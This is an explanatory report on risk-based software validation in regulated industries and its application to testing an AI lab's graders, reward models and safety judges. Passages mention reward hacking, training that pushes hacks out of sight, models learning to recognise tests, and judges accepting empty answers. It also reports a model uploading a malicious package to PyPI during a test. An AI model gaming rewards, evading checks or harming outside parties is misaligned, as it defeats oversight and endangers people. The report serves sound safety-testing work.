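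Both industry and the regulator complained. Vicenty reported that manufacturers had asked for clearer expectations and a more iterative approach because software changes quickly. Advocates of reform often claim that traditional validation is 80 percent documentation and 20 percent testing, a ratio best treated as a slogan. The second edition of GAMP 5 (2022) added an appendix on critical thinking. The FDA now recommends system logs and other digital records instead of paper, screenshots and copies of results that the software already stores.

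The law did not require this much documentation. In 2002 the FDA was already asking developers to take the least burdensome approach and to match their effort to the software's intended use and safety risk. Companies could have done less for low-risk software for two decades, but many were apparently afraid to. The new guidance repeats the principle with worked examples, which may make it easier for a quality manager to defend a short record to an inspector.

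### Which software the new guidance covers

The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (February 3, 2026) defines computer software assurance as a risk-based way to establish and maintain confidence that software is fit for its intended use. A company first decides whether it has a duty to validate the software, based on what it uses the software for.

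Software that automates production, inspection or testing is covered, and so is software that maintains quality records. The duty also extends to supporting software, such as programs that run automated tests on a production system, though these usually carry less risk and need less work. The FDA generally places the following outside it:

- email and accounting software
- networking
- user authentication
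- backup and restore, and similar infrastructure that is not specific to production or quality

Vicenty told the webinar audience that a company would be wise to make sure its email works, but the regulation does not require the company to validate it.

Whether a product needs validation can depend on how the manufacturer uses it. A rented cloud storage service needs validation if the manufacturer keeps official quality records on it, but not if it holds only production data that are not part of those records. A debugger, a tool that lets a programmer step through code line by line, does not need validation if the programmer removes all its content before the finished system goes into use. The FDA recommends that companies write down how they reached each decision.

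### From intended use to risk

A large system may do dozens of jobs, so the FDA recommends looking at the intended use of each feature or function separately. In one of its examples, a manufacturer types time and temperature readings from a curing process into a spreadsheet. Because the spreadsheet only keeps a record, assessing the vendor and installing the program properly may be enough. If the manufacturer then adds a formula that calculates statistics to monitor the process, the formula may need its own validation.

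The company then lists the failures that are reasonably foreseeable, whether or not they are likely. A power cut is unlikely on any particular day, but the company can reasonably expect one over the years a factory uses a system. The FDA also mentions wrong configuration, poor security, faulty data transfer and operator error. Asking what is foreseeable avoids having to estimate probabilities, which are often guesswork for software. A company can easily foresee that a purity calculation might be wrong, even though it has no sensible way to calculate the chance that next year's update will introduce such a bug.

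The company rates a function as high process risk if any of its failures could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. Process risk is the potential to compromise production or the quality system. The FDA distinguishes it from medical device risk, which is the potential for the device to harm a patient or user. Functions that control a critical temperature, or that accept or reject products with little or no human review, are generally high-risk, while functions that only collect data for someone to review generally are not. The FDA accepts that risk is a spectrum and lets companies use labels such as "moderate" or "low", but for its own purposes it treats everything below high as one class.

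A software function's risk can depend on whether a person checks its output, as in two versions of an example restocking system. In the first, the software orders materials and delivers them to the production line, and a qualified person checks them before use. Delivering the wrong material would be a quality problem, but the person should reject it, so the function is rated intermediate risk. In the second, the software also checks the materials, and no person looks at them before use. The wrong material could then end up in a device, so the same ordering function is rated high risk.

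This reasoning depends on the person being able to spot the mistake. Someone checking materials can compare a label with an order, but other mistakes are much harder to spot in a single case. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes an AI tool that rated the seriousness of manufacturing deviations for a European drug company. The quality team approved every rating, and each looked plausible. When Bhandari and the company compared several months of ratings by site, they found that one site had never received a high rating. The model had been trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but this site did packaging. Its deviation reports lacked words such as "sterile", so the model rated them too low.

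A company that had classified this tool by the restocking example would have counted on a check that the quality team could not perform. In such a case, someone should test the human check too, for example by inserting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. Draft Annex 22, a European annex on AI, would have companies monitor reviewers this way when they use human review to justify testing a model less.

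### Choosing the tests

Riskier functions need more evidence. For a high-risk function, the effort should match the harm the device could do; for other functions, it should match the damage to production or the quality system. The FDA divides testing into two broad kinds. In scripted testing, someone writes the test cases in advance, and a person or a program carries them out. In unscripted testing, nobody prescribes the tester's actions. The tester may work through realistic sequences of use (scenario testing), try things that have caused failures before (error guessing), or design new tests on the spot in response to what the software does (exploratory testing).

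The examples in the guidance apply these choices function by function:

| Function | Effect of a failure | High process risk? | Work in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a record when a product fails its specification | Delay, since staff also separate and label the product | No | Exploratory testing |
| Asking whether to recall or correct products already sold | A necessary recall might never start | Yes | Detailed script, repeated in various scenarios |
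| Recording employees' training | Damaged training records | No | Unscripted attempts to break the system, such as deleting its audit trail |
| Connecting an analysis program to company databases | Staff might miss a quality trend | Yes | Detailed script, repeated in various scenarios |
| The same program's help menu | Little effect on safety | No | Nothing beyond assessing the system and supplier and installing it |

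The same product opens the failure records and issues the recall prompt. Under a traditional approach, the maker might have tested the whole product to one standard, and so tested the prompt too little or the rest too much.

The FDA acknowledges that unscripted testing may suit some high-risk functions better than scripted testing. In the chromatograph example, a script that specifies a purity of 100 percent will pass every time and miss the error, but an experienced analyst who remembers an earlier mistake with purity might try 50 percent and see that the answer does not change. The FDA also acknowledges that a company may save effort by automating scripts for low-risk functions.

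Companies may also need fewer tests of their own if they already inspect all the output of a process, monitor its critical measurements, or have good evidence from the software's vendor. For some low-risk functions, the vendor's evidence may be enough. Vendors do not always let customers inspect them, so the FDA suggests alternatives such as certifications and records of how the vendor develops and tests its software.

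Manufacturers analyze software changes the same way. In one example, a vendor runs the software and updates it automatically. The vendor supplies a summary of each change and its test results, and the manufacturer works out how the change affects its own use before deciding what to test. If a device needed FDA approval before sale, the manufacturer generally has to notify the agency 30 days before making a change to production software that could foreseeably compromise safety. Other changes may go into an annual report.

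### What goes in the record

The FDA recommends keeping enough evidence to show that someone assessed the software function and that it performs as intended. The record should give the intended use, the result of the risk analysis, the tests, any problems found, whether the software was judged acceptable, and who did the work and when. It may also need a signature from someone with authority to approve it. For a robust scripted test, the record also includes the step-by-step procedure, the expected results, and the outcome of every test case.

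The guidance's complete sample record for a low-risk function takes up less than a page. In the example, a spreadsheet graphs data about products that failed their specifications, and other controls keep those products from leaving the factory. The fictional tester, Jane Smith, creates, reads, updates and deletes an analysis. When she types text into a field meant for numbers, the row immediately shows an error. The manufacturer adds a rule that accepts only numbers, the test passes on the second attempt, and Smith records the problem and its solution.

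The problem Smith found was easy to notice. She recorded that the calculated fields updated correctly but gave no expected values, so a later reader cannot tell whether she compared the results with an independent calculation or simply saw the numbers change. Leaving them out was reasonable for a graph that nobody uses to release products. But a company that used the same format for the chromatograph's formula would have little evidence that the formula wasn't silently giving wrong results.

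### Who has to follow which rules

The guidance is not binding. In FDA guidance, "should" means a recommendation, and a company may use another method that satisfies the law. However, Part 820 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR) legally requires device makers to validate. Since February 2, 2026, Part 820 has incorporated ISO 13485, an international quality standard for medical devices, which requires companies to match their validation effort to the risk. The FDA published a final version of its guidance in September 2025, then revised it to fit the amended rule.

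The guidance covers software that device makers use in production and in their quality systems. It replaces only one section of the 2002 guidance, and the FDA refers companies to that older document for software that is inside a device or is itself a device.

Drug makers in the United States work under different rules. Part 211 of the same title requires them to calibrate, inspect or check automated equipment under a written programme, and to check that data entering and leaving their computer systems are accurate. Part 11 applies to electronic records that other FDA rules require, for both drugs and devices. According to the FDA's 2002 guidance, companies validating systems that keep such records must make sure that users can recognise invalid or altered ones. The FDA has since chosen not to enforce some of Part 11's own validation requirements, but it says companies must still meet the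 separate requirement to validate device production software. A drug company may use the reasoning in the 2026 guidance, but it cannot cite it as the FDA's policy for drugs.

In Europe, companies that make medicines follow Annex 11 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice, which covers computerised systems. The current version dates from 2011. A proposed revision would expand the periodic review of each system, according to *Annex 11 2011 Version vs. Annex 11 2025 Draft Version*, a comparison by the consultancy ProPharma. Under the 2011 text, companies should confirm that a system remains validated and compliant. The draft would also have them check whether it is still fit for its intended use and whether they need to validate it again. The American guidance may have some influence on the revision, since European regulators originally planned to review the FDA's draft for possible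 relevance, according to GMP Publishing's *EMA Concept Paper on the Revision of EU GMP Annex 11*.

The revision is still unfinished. The public consultation closed on October 7, 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's (EMA's) *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026). In *European GMP Regulations*, Paris (2026) reported from an industry conference that by April 2026 the drafting group had sorted about 2,900 comments but had not yet reviewed them in detail. The EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of the last quarter of 2026 for sending a final text to the European Commission. On November 25, Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad* still described the revision as work in progress.

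The target may slip. The same work plan scheduled the final text of Annex 15, on qualification and validation, for the end of 2026, but the ECA's *Corrigendum* (2026) reports a new timetable under which the Commission would publish it in April 2028. The 2011 version of Annex 11 applies until the Commission publishes a new one.

### Criticism of the FDA's approach

People who commented on the draft generally liked its focus on risk. Their objections were mostly about consistency with other rules, according to *FDA finalizes device production and quality system software guidance* (Craven, 2025). They wanted the FDA to adopt the definitions and principles of ICH Q9, an international guideline on managing quality risks in medicines. They also worried that the draft's title might conflict with an international definition of a computerised system, questioned whether it should cover tools for managing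 software through its life cycle, and said it lacked a discussion of cybersecurity.

In response to some of these comments, the FDA added a reference to its cybersecurity guidance, a section defining types of cloud service, and more examples of testing. It kept the title and its definition of software assurance, and it did not bring the document closer to ICH Q9, although the commenters had asked it to.

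Because of that refusal, a company that makes both drugs and devices might have to rate the same failure in two different ways. ICH Q9 defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, whereas the FDA's guidance is based on whether a failure is reasonably foreseeable. A severe but very improbable failure might therefore get a modest score under ICH Q9 and a high risk class under the FDA's guidance. The FDA's approach seems better suited to software faults, whose probabilities are hard to estimate. But it gives companies little help in choosing among the many foreseeable failures, and two teams acting in good faith could choose differently.

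One of the guidance's examples shows how much freedom this leaves. The analysis program in the table above connects to databases and produces reports from their data. The FDA rates the connection as high-risk because bad data could hide a quality trend. It rates the reports as not high-risk because, in this example, nobody intends to use them for quality decisions. But if nobody uses the reports that way, it is hard to see how bad data in them could lead anyone to miss an important trend. If staff do use the reports to look for trends, a wrong calculation could hide one just as a bad connection could. The manufacturer writes the statement of intended use, so it can reduce its testing by writing a narrow one. Someone independent should compare that statement with what staff actually do with the reports.

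### Does validation prevent failures?

The evidence is thin, and the best-known figures are the FDA's recall counts for 1992 to 1998. Software failures accounted for 242 of the device recalls in the study, or 7.7 percent, and later changes to the software caused 192 of those 242. The FDA presents validation and related engineering practices as a principal way to avoid such defects.

The figures are a good reason to test changes, but they do not show how well validation works. They do not include how many of the 192 changes were validated before release, or how many validated changes caused no trouble. The regulation requiring validation took effect in June 1997, near the end of the period, so the totals cannot show whether recalls fell afterwards. They also appear to cover mainly the software in devices, not the tools that factories use to make them. And because a recall happens only after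 someone notices a problem, the count omits bugs that went unnoticed.

There is less evidence for the newer approach. The FDA writes that it "believes" a risk-based approach would focus companies' efforts better, but it gives invented examples and no data on failures. Moving effort from page numbers to dosage calculations is sensible even without a trial, so the lack of data isn't a reason to reject the approach. But a company that cuts its testing of low-risk functions cannot cite evidence that the cuts are safe. It could collect some by recording every fault it later finds in those functions, the tests it had skipped, and the harm the fault did.

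## Which of an AI lab's tools need the most testing?

An AI lab can decide which tools to test most thoroughly by asking four questions about each one:

1. What do people rely on the tool to do?
2. How could it foreseeably fail?
3. What would that failure do to the model, or to a decision about releasing it?
4. Would a later step catch the failure?

The first three questions adapt the FDA's steps for factory software, which start with the software's intended use, then consider how it could foreseeably fail and what harm could result. Car and aircraft makers have detailed methods for answering the fourth. Code generators and test programs produce and check the software in their vehicles before it is installed, much as a lab's tools train and evaluate a model.

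### Listing the uses and the failures

A lab should ask the questions separately for each use of a tool. The same reward model may set rewards in training, select examples for fine-tuning, and help a researcher compare two small experiments. A fault in its scores could change a released model if the lab trains on the scores or on examples selected with them. If only the researcher uses the scores, the fault would probably just waste some work.

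People who list possible failures from memory tend to list failures they have already seen. In *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*, Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch describe two methods that are more systematic, which they tried on all the development tools for one car supplier's product family. In the first, the analyst divides a tool into functions, such as reading, transforming and writing files, and asks what could go wrong in each. In the second, the analyst looks only at the tool's output, divides it into parts, and combines each part with guide words such as "too many", "too few" and "wrong".

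Here is the second method applied to the text that a grader receives:

| Part of the grader's input | Too much | Too little | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Text from a second task | Last instruction cut off | Task from another episode |
| Model's work | Private reasoning included | End of a long answer cut off | Answer from an earlier attempt |
| Rubric | Two versions at once | No rubric | Out-of-date rubric |

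An analyst can fill in this table without reading any code, and one of its nine entries is the fault that affected several Claude models. Wildmoser and colleagues found that analysing a tool's functions took significantly more effort than analysing its outputs, partly because it produced many versions of the same failure. The extra effort was worthwhile for tools that later needed thorough testing, because the analysis showed which functions to test. A lab could use the output method to rank its tools, then use the function method only for those near the top.

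### How car makers rate their software tools

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles. One part, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), includes rules for deciding which software tools a car maker must qualify, meaning show with evidence that they are fit for their job. *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2016), a guide from the German electrical industry association ZVEI, explains the two ratings used in these rules.

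Tool impact (TI) is about whether a malfunction could put an error into a safety-related part of the car, or fail to detect one that is already there. The maker chooses TI1 if it can argue that neither is possible, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection (TD) is the maker's confidence that something in the tool or in a later step would prevent or detect the wrong output. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 medium and TD3 low. Together they give a tool confidence level (TCL):

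| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TI1** | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| **TI2** | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

The name is confusing, because a higher level means that the tool needs more evidence. A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. For the other two levels, Iskande, in *ISO 26262 Essentials*, lists four methods:

- showing that people have used the tool for the same purpose in similar conditions
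- assessing how its supplier developed it
- validating it with tests
- developing it under a recognised safety standard

The choice depends on the confidence level and on how strict the safety requirements are for that part of the car. The standard grades this strictness from A to D.

ZVEI gives the example of a program that generates C code from a model of what the software should do. If nobody systematically tests the generated code, the program is at TCL3. If engineers fully verify the code, or generate it again with a second program and compare the results, it is at TCL1. ZVEI warns that this rating may become invalid if the maker later removes the second program. A program that only inspects code for one class of error can also be at TCL3, even though it generates no code, if no other test checks for that class.

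An AI lab could not rank its tools by these levels alone. Almost any tool could affect the model, so nearly all would be at TI2, and those without a reliable later check would end up at TCL3. Car makers can separate such tools by the safety grade of the part. A lab needs its own measure of harm, which the third question provides.

The car industry has since extended the method to AI. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), a specification for AI in vehicles, has a clause on confidence in the frameworks and tools that developers use to build AI models.

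### How aviation's levels differ

Aircraft makers use DO-330, a standard for qualifying software tools, alongside DO-178C, the main standard for onboard software. According to Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools to the industry, a maker must qualify any tool it uses to meet a DO-178C objective without verifying the tool's output. Guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), lists five tool qualification levels, of which TQL-1 is the most demanding. The level depends on the tool's role and on the grade of the aircraft software, which runs from A, where a failure would be most severe, to D.

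| The tool's role | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| It could miss an error, and the maker uses its result to drop or reduce another check | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| It could miss an error, but the other checks remain | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

*DO-330/ED-215* (Pothon, 2013) explains the principle behind the middle row, which is that aircraft software should pass through several filters, each of which may catch what another missed. A tool that replaces one of these filters therefore needs more evidence than a tool that adds one. If the maker can't get that evidence, it may qualify the tool at the lower level and keep the filter it would have replaced. Similarly, a lab that wants a language model to replace the people who read its test transcripts can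 either test that model more thoroughly or keep the readers.

Labs should not copy the large gap between the top row and the others. Aircraft makers can demand less of a checking tool because other checks remain. A lab may have only one evaluation for a particular dangerous behaviour, and if that evaluation is wrong, no other check will catch the behaviour before the model reaches users.

### Ranking eight tools at an imaginary lab

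Suppose a lab trains a model in 200 RL environments. A 40-line module removes the reasoning from each episode's record and assembles the text that the grader receives. A reward model scores half the episodes, and programs written for each environment score the rest. Before release, a safety evaluation puts the model in several hundred risky situations, and a language model judges its behaviour. This judge is built on the same base model as the reward model, and the same 40-line module prepares its input.

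The lab rates the effect of a tool's failure as high, medium or low, and the chance that a later step would catch it as good, partial or poor. It ranks every tool with good detection below the others, as the car makers do. Within each group, it sorts tools by effect, then by detection, and breaks ties by how much of the lab's work passes through the tool.

| Rank | Tool | What people rely on it to do | A foreseeable failure | Effect | Later detection |
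|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Code that assembles the grader's input | Give every grader the full answer without the reasoning | Includes the reasoning, or cuts off long answers | High | Poor |
| 2 | Release-deciding safety evaluation | Show whether the model is safe to release | Judge passes dangerous behaviour | High | Poor |
| 3 | Production reward model | Score half of all episodes | Favours confident wrong answers | High | Partial |
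| 4 | Test-data decontamination filter | Keep test questions out of the training data | Misses reworded questions | Medium | Poor |
| 5 | Environment grader | Score one environment | Accepts a shortcut | Medium | Partial |
| 6 | Labelling interface | Record which answer a labeller chose | Swaps the two answers | High | Good |
| 7 | Experiment dashboard | Display training curves | Shows the wrong run | Low | Good |
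| 8 | Cluster scheduler | Assign jobs to processors | Restarts a job from an old copy | Low | Good |

The code that assembles the graders' input needs the most testing because every grader depends on it. If it cuts off the end of long answers, neither the reward model nor the safety judge receives the model's last actions, so a model that did something dangerous in its final step could earn a high reward and then pass the evaluation. If it includes the model's reasoning in the input, training may make that reasoning less useful to the people who monitor it. The reward model is a much larger system with more ways to fail, but its failures affect only the episodes it scores.

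A tool's rank determines how much confidence the lab needs in it, but the work required to reach that confidence depends largely on the tool's complexity. An engineer can read 40 lines of code in an hour and test them with a few dozen prepared episodes, whereas nobody can examine every answer that a reward model might have to score.

The safety evaluation comes second because if it fails, the lab's next chance to notice is after release. The reward model affects more of the training than any other grader, but the lab's staff try out the trained model before release and would probably notice some of the bad behavior caused by a faulty reward model. They would be less likely to notice confident errors in subjects they don't know.

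A decontamination filter that lets test questions into the training data raises test scores, so the tests can't reveal the fault. The effect is medium because the release decision also depends on private questions the lab wrote after collecting its training data. Without those questions, the filter would rank above the reward model.

The environment grader's effect is rated medium, even though it scores perhaps one episode in 200, because training could reward a narrow, fairly harmless fault that then develops into different and more dangerous behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic lists this as a possible source of misalignment. Detection is partial because the lab also tests the model on similar tasks with a separately written grader.

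If the labelling interface swapped the answers, the reward model would learn the opposite of what labellers wanted, so the effect would be large. The lab has a good chance of catching this because one comparison in twenty has an obvious answer, and it checks these for wrong choices before using the labels. If the lab stopped including such comparisons, the interface would move up to second or third place.

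The dashboard and the scheduler need the least testing because engineers make their decisions from the stored logs, which would show a fault in either tool. The dashboard needs slightly more testing than the scheduler because a wrong graph looks normal, while a badly scheduled job usually stops or visibly loses progress.

### When a later check shares the fault

The detection ratings are the hardest part of the ranking to get right. A drug factory's laboratory measures tablets with an instrument that had no part in making them. If the tablet press puts in too little of the drug, the instrument is unlikely to have an error that hides the shortfall. The quality unit can then reject the batch, and the company loses only that batch.

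A lab's later checks are often less separate from its training. Suppose that a check working independently would miss a fault with probability m, and that a share s of all faults also affects the check in a way that hides them. The chance of missing a fault is then

s + (1 − s) × m

If m is 5 percent and s is 30 percent, the check misses 33.5 percent of faults. Improving the check until m is 1 percent reduces this only to 30.7 percent. Reducing s to 10 percent, with m still at 5 percent, reduces it to 14.5 percent. When tools and checks have much in common, a lab gains more by separating them than by making the checks more accurate.

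Two sources that seem independent can share data without anyone realising. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2019) describes a fictional lane-detection project with two sets of human annotations. The second set turns out to be a copy of the first, with every position shifted by the same amount, so their agreement is no evidence that either is right. The project also has two models that use the same camera and software framework. A fault in the camera, or in a framework component they share, could make both models fail.

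Even careful people can overestimate how independent two tools are. Elsewhere in the same example, Radlak and colleagues rate PyTorch and TensorFlow at TCL1 because they have different internal designs and the project tests the final models extensively. But on NVIDIA's processors, both frameworks use some of the same NVIDIA libraries, so a bug in those libraries could affect both.

A judge model used in evaluation can also share flaws with the reward model used in training. If the imaginary lab's reward model scores confident answers too highly, training will make the model sound more confident, and the safety judge may well overrate those answers too, since it comes from the same base model. Anthropic uses the same monitoring tools to watch reinforcement learning and to filter examples for supervised fine-tuning. This is efficient, but both checks would miss any behaviour that the tools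 can't recognise.

Training can also weaken a check that was initially independent. Redwood Research notes that if a lab selects against the reward hacking it observes, the lab may only push the model towards kinds that are harder to observe. Similarly, training on tests meant to tempt a model into misbehaving could teach it to recognise when it is being tested. In both cases, the model's results improve while the check becomes less informative.

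A lab should also be cautious about checks whose accuracy it has not measured. Anthropic checked its environments before training and found numerous problems, but when it assessed Mythos Preview, it had not measured how effective those checks were. By the car makers' standard, a lab would struggle to justify high confidence in such a check.

Even if a later check finds a fault, rejecting a model costs far more than rejecting a batch of tablets. The lab may have to discard months of training, so it will be tempted to release the model and explain the fault. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview to selected customers despite the errors it had found in its processes. That may have been sensible, but it shows that a lab that finds a fault will not necessarily withhold or retrain the model.

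For each later check, the lab should list the code, data and models that the check shares with the tool, and ask whether the particular failure would affect both. A second grader that uses the same answer-comparing program will repeat that program's mistakes, but it may still catch a badly written rubric. An engineer who notices separate answer-comparing programs for training and evaluation will naturally want to merge them, which is normally good programming because a single program is easier to maintain. But merging them removes an independent check, so the lab should then lower its detection rating for both uses.

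### Does research code change too fast to validate?

Researchers may change a grader several times a day. If validation takes a month, they will no longer be using the version that gets approved. This is a good reason not to copy the traditional sequence of signed documents, but software can do much of the checking in the time it takes to save a change.

For the assembly code, an engineer could prepare 30 episodes that cover every record format, each with one unique string in the reasoning and another at the end of the answer. The test fails if the first string reaches the grader or the second doesn't. The test takes seconds, and the lab can refuse any change that fails it. Researchers can rewrite the code every day without rewriting the test, because graders should still receive the whole answer and none of the reasoning.

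When an aircraft maker changes a qualified tool or the environment it runs in, the FAA expects the maker to analyse the effects. A lab could automate much of this by recording which tools depend on which files. It could then test every tool that uses PyTorch when a new version is installed, and skip testing when only the dashboard's colour scheme changes. DO-330 also has the tool's user, not only its developer, validate the tool where it will run. Pothon expects this division of work to make it easier to renew a qualification after, for example, a workstation upgrade.

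Reward models and safety judges take longer to test, so a lab should keep the same version of each throughout a training run or evaluation and test any replacement before using it. Code for small experiments doesn't need formal tests until someone wants to use it or its results to train a model for release. The objection is strongest for an environment finished the night before a big run, but the imaginary lab can start with its other 199 and add the new one later.

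Rapid change also makes testing more necessary, because a lab can't rely on past experience with a tool that keeps changing. Car makers may cite a tool's record as evidence only if people used it for the same purpose and in similar conditions, and a recently rewritten grader has no such record.

### Harms that nobody foresaw

A ranking by foreseeable harm can miss failures that nobody thought of. Wildmoser and colleagues concede that an analyst can hardly ever show that a list of failures is complete, because nobody knows how many faults a tool has. They suggest comparing methods by how many known faults each would have covered. A lab could try this on its own past incidents and those other labs have published. The guide words cover the reversed reward at OpenAI well, because it is simply a wrong score. They cover the goblins under "wrong preference", but that phrase is too vague to have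 led anyone to a useful test.

The ranking does not depend entirely on such lists, however. A reward model belongs near the top because any flaw in its scores would affect so much of the training. That rank justifies open-ended testing and reading of samples, which might reveal a strange preference that nobody had predicted. An unforeseen failure is more dangerous in a tool near the bottom, which hardly anyone examines. A lab could reserve perhaps a tenth of its testing time for low-ranked tools chosen at random.

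A lab should also rank a tool again whenever people start using it differently. For example, a manager might start reading safety scores from the dashboard instead of the evaluation report. If the dashboard shows the wrong run, she may now approve the wrong model, even though the dashboard's code hasn't changed. The lab should also rank the affected tools again when it loses a later check or discovers a new kind of fault.

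A recent incident suggests that the third question is too narrow and should include harm to people outside the lab. Anthropic reports that during a cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most programmers install Python software. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A lab that considered only the effect on the model and on the release decision would have overlooked the risk to everyone else. Including that risk could change the ranking of the eight tools. The scheduler assigns jobs to machines, and if some of those machines can reach the internet, a scheduling mistake could put a dangerous test online, which would place the scheduler near the top of the table.

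## How can a lab test a reward model or a grader?

A lab needs several tests to check whether a reward model is sound, because each catches some faults that the others miss. Most of these tests also work on language models that act as judges and on programs that compare an answer with a stored solution.

### How two scores become a preference

To train a reward model on people's choices, developers need a rule that turns the scores of two answers into the probability that a person would choose one over the other. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

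P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the formula gives an 82 percent probability that a labeller would choose A. Training reduces a penalty, log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen))), which is small when the chosen answer has a much higher score. In this example, the penalty is 0.20 if the labeller chose A and 1.70 if the labeller chose B. If the labeller chose B, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to raise B's score relative to A's.

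Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would also give 82 percent. A score of zero therefore doesn't mean an answer is neutral, and a score of 3 on one question isn't necessarily better than a score of 2 on another.

Developers normally check a reward model on held-out pairs, which are pairs of answers that they didn't use to train it. Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer that people chose. A reward model with low accuracy is clearly bad, but high accuracy doesn't show that a lab can safely train another model against it. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever answers score highest, and these may differ from the ordinary answers in the held-out pairs.

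Suppose a reward model adds half a point to any answer that contains the phrase "as experts agree", which appears in one ordinary answer out of 10,000. A test on 2,000 pairs covers 4,000 answers, and there is a 67 percent chance that none of them contains the phrase. Even if one does, it can change the measured accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points.

Training can make this tiny flaw very common. In the formula from the account of OpenAI's 2019 bug, an answer's probability grows with e^(r/β). With a penalty strength β of 0.05, an extra half point of reward multiplies the odds of an answer by e^10, or about 22,000. If the answers are otherwise equally good, a fully trained model would use the phrase in about 69 percent of its answers.

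### Does benchmark accuracy predict the result of training?

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 questions. About 70 percent of the questions came from real users and had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. In most of the test, the reward model has to give its highest score to the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25 percent.

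The questions cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. A tie is a question with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, without scoring, say, red much higher than green. The best reward model in the study averaged 84.1 percent but scored only 66.3 percent on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u.

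Malik and colleagues then compared these scores with how well the reward models performed in use. In one experiment, a language model wrote 16 answers to each question and the reward model picked one. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. This strong correlation makes the benchmark useful to a lab that wants a reward model for choosing among answers.

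The relationship was much weaker when they used 17 of the reward models for reinforcement learning. Low benchmark scores were somewhat predictive of poor results, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 percent produced about equally good language models. Some of the highest scorers gave poor results because they did not share a starting model with the language model being trained, or had learned from different questions. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a prerequisite but "not sufficient". They advise developers to build their own reward model from a high scorer's recipe instead of using the finished model.

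Other studies also found only a loose relationship between a reward model's or grader's accuracy and the results of training with it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF (2024)* reports that among the top reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench went with worse results after training. In the survey by Gupta and Joshi, judges with an accuracy of 81 percent or less made the trained model worse than it was before training, while judges with at least 92 percent improved it. But a far more accurate answer checker raised another model's results by only 0.8 points. A judge that worked through a checklist also trained better models than specialised reward models that scored higher on RewardBench. A lab can use a benchmark to reject bad reward models, but it needs other tests to choose among the good ones.

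### Known answers, signs and scales

The easiest test is to score a set of answers whose correct ranking is obvious. For the question "What is 1/4 + 1/4?", an engineer might write a correct answer with a clear explanation, a correct answer with no explanation, a wrong answer, an empty answer, and a single colon. The lab should not start the training run unless the two correct answers score highest.

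The test should check the number that the training algorithm receives, after the software has applied every weight and penalty. OpenAI's 2019 sign-flip bug was in the code that combined the reward with the penalty, so testing the reward model alone would not have caught it.

Worthless answers belong in the set because some judges accept them. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which researchers gave language-model judges single symbols, or openings such as "Thought process:" with no answer after them. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted these 80.6 percent of the time and GPT-4o 14.6 percent. When researchers trained a model against a judge with this weakness, 94 percent of its outputs became "Thought Process:".

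An error in the scale of the scores is harder to detect. If a code change doubles every score, the order of the answers stays the same, so the accuracy does too. But the penalty for drifting from the original model now counts for half as much relative to the reward, so the trained model can drift further and produce stranger text before the penalty stops it.

Scale matters even more when a lab adds several rewards together. Suppose an honest answer beats a flattering one by 1 point on the main reward but loses by 3 points on a reward for user approval. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the honest answer wins by 0.2 points, but with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it loses by 0.2. To catch these changes, a lab can record the average and spread of each reward on a fixed set of answers, then recheck their ranking on the weighted total.

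### Changes that should and should not alter the score

An engineer can also change an answer in a way that has a known effect on the right verdict, then check whether the grader responds correctly. This method, called metamorphic testing, can produce thousands of test cases without anyone having to mark them.

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four common set-ups of programs that check mathematical answers. She applied 43 kinds of change to 4,990 correct answers, which gave 307,420 verdicts. Some changes, such as adding a full stop or writing a fraction as a decimal, kept the meaning, so any rejection was certainly an error. The four set-ups accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of these equivalent answers. Two of them were configurations of the same software library, yet they disagreed on 49.9 percent of the cases. In one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93 percent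 of the failures, which an engineer could fix easily.

Other changes, such as adding 1 to the answer, made it wrong. One program rejected all these wrong answers when the correct answer was below 10,000 and accepted them all when it was 10,000 or more. The program allowed a relative error of 0.01 percent, which is exactly the difference between 10,000 and 10,001. A tester who tried only small numbers would have found nothing wrong, like the tester who entered a purity of 100 percent in the chromatograph's software.

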